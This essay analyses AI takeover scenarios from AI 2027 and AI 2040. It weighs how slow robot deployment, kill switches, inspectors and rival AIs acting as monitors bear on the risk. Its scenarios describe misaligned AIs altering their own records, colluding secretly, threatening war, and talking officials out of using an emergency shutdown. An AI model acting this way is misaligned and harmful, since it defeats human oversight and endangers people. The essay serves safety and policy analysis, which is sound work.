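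AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. That wouldn't make the robot's hands more durable, but a government might still build factories early in case the hands improved. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *The Industrial Explosion* that faster industrial growth could let an AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many ways of taking over require control of new physical infrastructure. The growth would also supply more energy and chips for improving the AI.

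Meanwhile, people could become dependent on the AI without any attack. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research would slow by half if the humans left in June 2027, but by September they can barely follow what the AIs are doing. Physical work would change more slowly, but people can lose those skills too. Suppose 4 per cent of the people who can run a power station without AI retire each year, and their successors never learn how. About 61 per cent of the original group would remain after 12 years, and about 18 per cent after 42 years. The successors might still turn the valves, but they would need the AI to tell them which ones. After a long robot delay, human labour would then still be necessary, but it would give people much less bargaining power.

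### Rival AIs as informers or partners

An AI from another company might expose what human testers had missed. In Veld's scenario for the AI Futures Project, OpenBrain has close competitors, and the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's model, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 isn't. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. Human scientists therefore find the results ambiguous, but the White House shuts Agent-4 down anyway.

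China's leading AI makes the opposite choice. Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4 and their company gives it to Deep-1, which is also misaligned. The two AIs secretly join forces, but by late November 2027 they estimate their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. They would lose their advantage by waiting, because America has far more computing power and is using it to improve Elara-3. They therefore threaten war and settle for a deal in which Elara-3 keeps Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe on behalf of America and its allies.

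The slow pace of industry limits both sides of this bargain. The misaligned AIs lack the robot economy they would need to win a war. People need almost a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only the AI that enforces the treaty. For the first few months, they enforce it by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and searching for hidden data centres and laboratories. The economy falls into disarray, and the treaty could collapse at any time. Data centres then gradually reopen as they get devices that let inspectors confirm that nobody is training AI there.

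It isn't clear why misaligned AIs would make deals with each other and not with people. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, Davidson suggested that one misaligned AI could report the others in exchange for a reward. People could back their offer with courts and laws they intended to keep, whereas AIs plotting to break the law would have less reason to trust one another. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, favoured offering such deals but doubted they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought people were unlikely to offer an ambitious AI a large share of all future resources. Once AIs were capable enough, people would also be unable to judge which AI's accusations were true.

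Another commenter there, Thane Ruthenis, argued that no deal with a superintelligence could be genuine, because people couldn't enforce it and the AI could rig any tool it gave them for checking. This objection would be weaker for a while if robots arrived late. An AI that still needed human workers could lose their labor by breaking its promise, as long as people found out and were able to stop work. Once robots had replaced those workers, the AI would need another reason to keep its promise.

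Having many companies doesn't guarantee a variety of AIs. Demski replied to Kokotajlo's post that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data, so the models might all go wrong in the same way.

### Whether developers stop when warned

In AI 2027, the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 despite the warning about it. Real developers have sometimes been more cautious. In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five questions each because longer ones had produced threats and declarations of love. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. That July, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, to run more safety tests.

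These decisions show that leading companies will sometimes accept delays and restrictions during a race. But the warnings about Bing and GPT-4o were much clearer than those in the scenario, because users had posted the chatbots' replies publicly. OpenBrain's committee has only circumstantial evidence about what Agent-4 might be planning.

The committee would also have to give up more than Microsoft or OpenAI did. It would set aside its best AI and build a less capable one, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot running, OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o, and the postponed model came out in August 2025. Neither company stopped developing better models. Both companies also made their own decisions, while the committee in AI 2027 includes government officials who are thinking about national defeat.

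These cases are therefore some evidence that developers respond to visible misbehaviour, but they show little about how anyone would respond to an AI that was suspected but behaved well. A patient AI would try to ensure that nobody ever saw such a clear warning. Extra years might help if smaller failures made developers more willing to stop, or if pausing became so routine that it no longer looked like surrender.

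### Keeping people necessary

Governments could try to preserve the period when AI depends on people. They might require that trained people make certain connections in the power grid or carry out an essential step in making chips. An AI that killed or drove away those people would then lose its electricity within days, or lose its supply of new processors.

The workers would need to understand the job, because people who only follow an AI's instructions are easy to replace. The rule would have to include funding for training without AI and for regular practice at running the equipment by hand, much as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The rule would make power and chips more expensive, and in some jobs people would cause accidents that machines would have avoided.

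One country would also find it hard to keep such a rule by itself. Suppose two economies of equal size could each double every year, but one slows its growth to 80 per cent a year to keep people necessary. After ten years, its rival would be almost three times as large. The pressure to drop the rule would increase every year, and a misaligned AI that recommended doing so could truthfully cite the gap.

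Even a rule that lasted would do more to keep people alive than to keep them in control, but people who discovered the problem late would still have something to withhold.

### Limits, switches and inspectors

A cap on the number of robots would address the build-up more directly. A footnote in AI 2040, which a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, mentions severe limits on robot production negotiated by the world's governments. Such a cap would forgo large benefits, because the same robots could build houses and care for the elderly. It would also become harder to maintain as robots became more useful.

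Governments could instead allow large fleets but insist on being able to switch them off. For example, each robot might stop working unless people renewed its permission every month. This control would have to be separate from the AI that ran the robots. In AI 2027, officials agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres in August 2027, but it does little good once Agent-5 has persuaded them that nothing is wrong.

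A hostile state might trigger a universal off switch, or the government that held it might use it to threaten everyone who depended on the robots. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could take over centrally run defences and use them to attack. He would rather make each place harder to harm, and he wants critical hardware to be designed from the start so that outsiders can verify it. Kokotajlo agrees that this approach is preferable where it works, but compares it to giving everyone body armour instead of having police. He thinks that with superintelligence, people must make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

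Both a cap and a switch would require inspectors in robot factories, which would be harder than monitoring chips. Alexander notes that only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. But many car suppliers could produce the motors and other parts that robots use, and a car factory can convert to making robots within months. Inspectors might do better to watch a few specialised components, such as hands, or to confine large robot factories to places they could visit. They could then count the robots and check where they went, but that wouldn't reveal whether the software running them was loyal.

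### The slower path in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, combines several of these measures with a delay in superintelligence. Under the plan, America and China take joint control of the AI chip supply and move existing chips into data centres that each side can inspect. Alexander says the necessary monitoring technology is one or two years from ready. The planners estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

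Companies then keep improving their AIs up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human minds and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. The AIs may not be fully trustworthy, so people keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. AIs from other companies and countries monitor everything they do. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. People continue to decide ordinary policy, and superintelligence is developed after this handover.

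The delay would give people time while they could still use it. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the companies would have to be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. In AI 2027, by contrast, most of the outside world first hears about Agent-4 from a leak.

But the plan slows software far more than industry. According to Rodriguez and Cox's audio and video account (2026), the economy would still roughly double every year. In Alexander's summary, AIs soon take most office jobs, and every citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Governments confine this growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, so that neither country races ahead. The zones in AI 2027 give Agent-5 an almost unregulated industry, so heavily inspected ones would be an improvement.

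If robots spread widely through those zones in the 2030s, a superintelligence built in 2040 might never need human workers. Plan A would then have removed the period when the AI depends on people, and people's safety would rest on having solved alignment by that date and on the limits on robots holding. That could still be a good exchange, because a decade of careful research before losing control is worth more than a decade of being useful to a hostile AI afterwards. But slow robot deployment would no longer provide a second line of defence.

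Critics doubt the plan would get that far. Semafor (2026) reported that people who want faster AI progress had already dismissed the fears behind it. Axios noted a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that politicians may never see AI and China as a single problem, and that the American government might take over the AI companies. Alexander admits that America makes only good decisions in the plan, though its rivals still act in their own interests and try to cheat.

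Governments also could not make the delay as long as they liked. Alexander expects a treaty to fall apart eventually, as the New START nuclear arms treaty did when it expired in 2026. The 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors never found might allow a secret project to reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. Ordinary computers would also keep improving until a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, and then inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough. This could happen sooner if researchers found a much more efficient way of training AI, which they would publish under Plan A. Governments that also held back robots until they trusted their AIs might need the treaty to last longer, while giving up much of the wealth meant to keep everyone in it.
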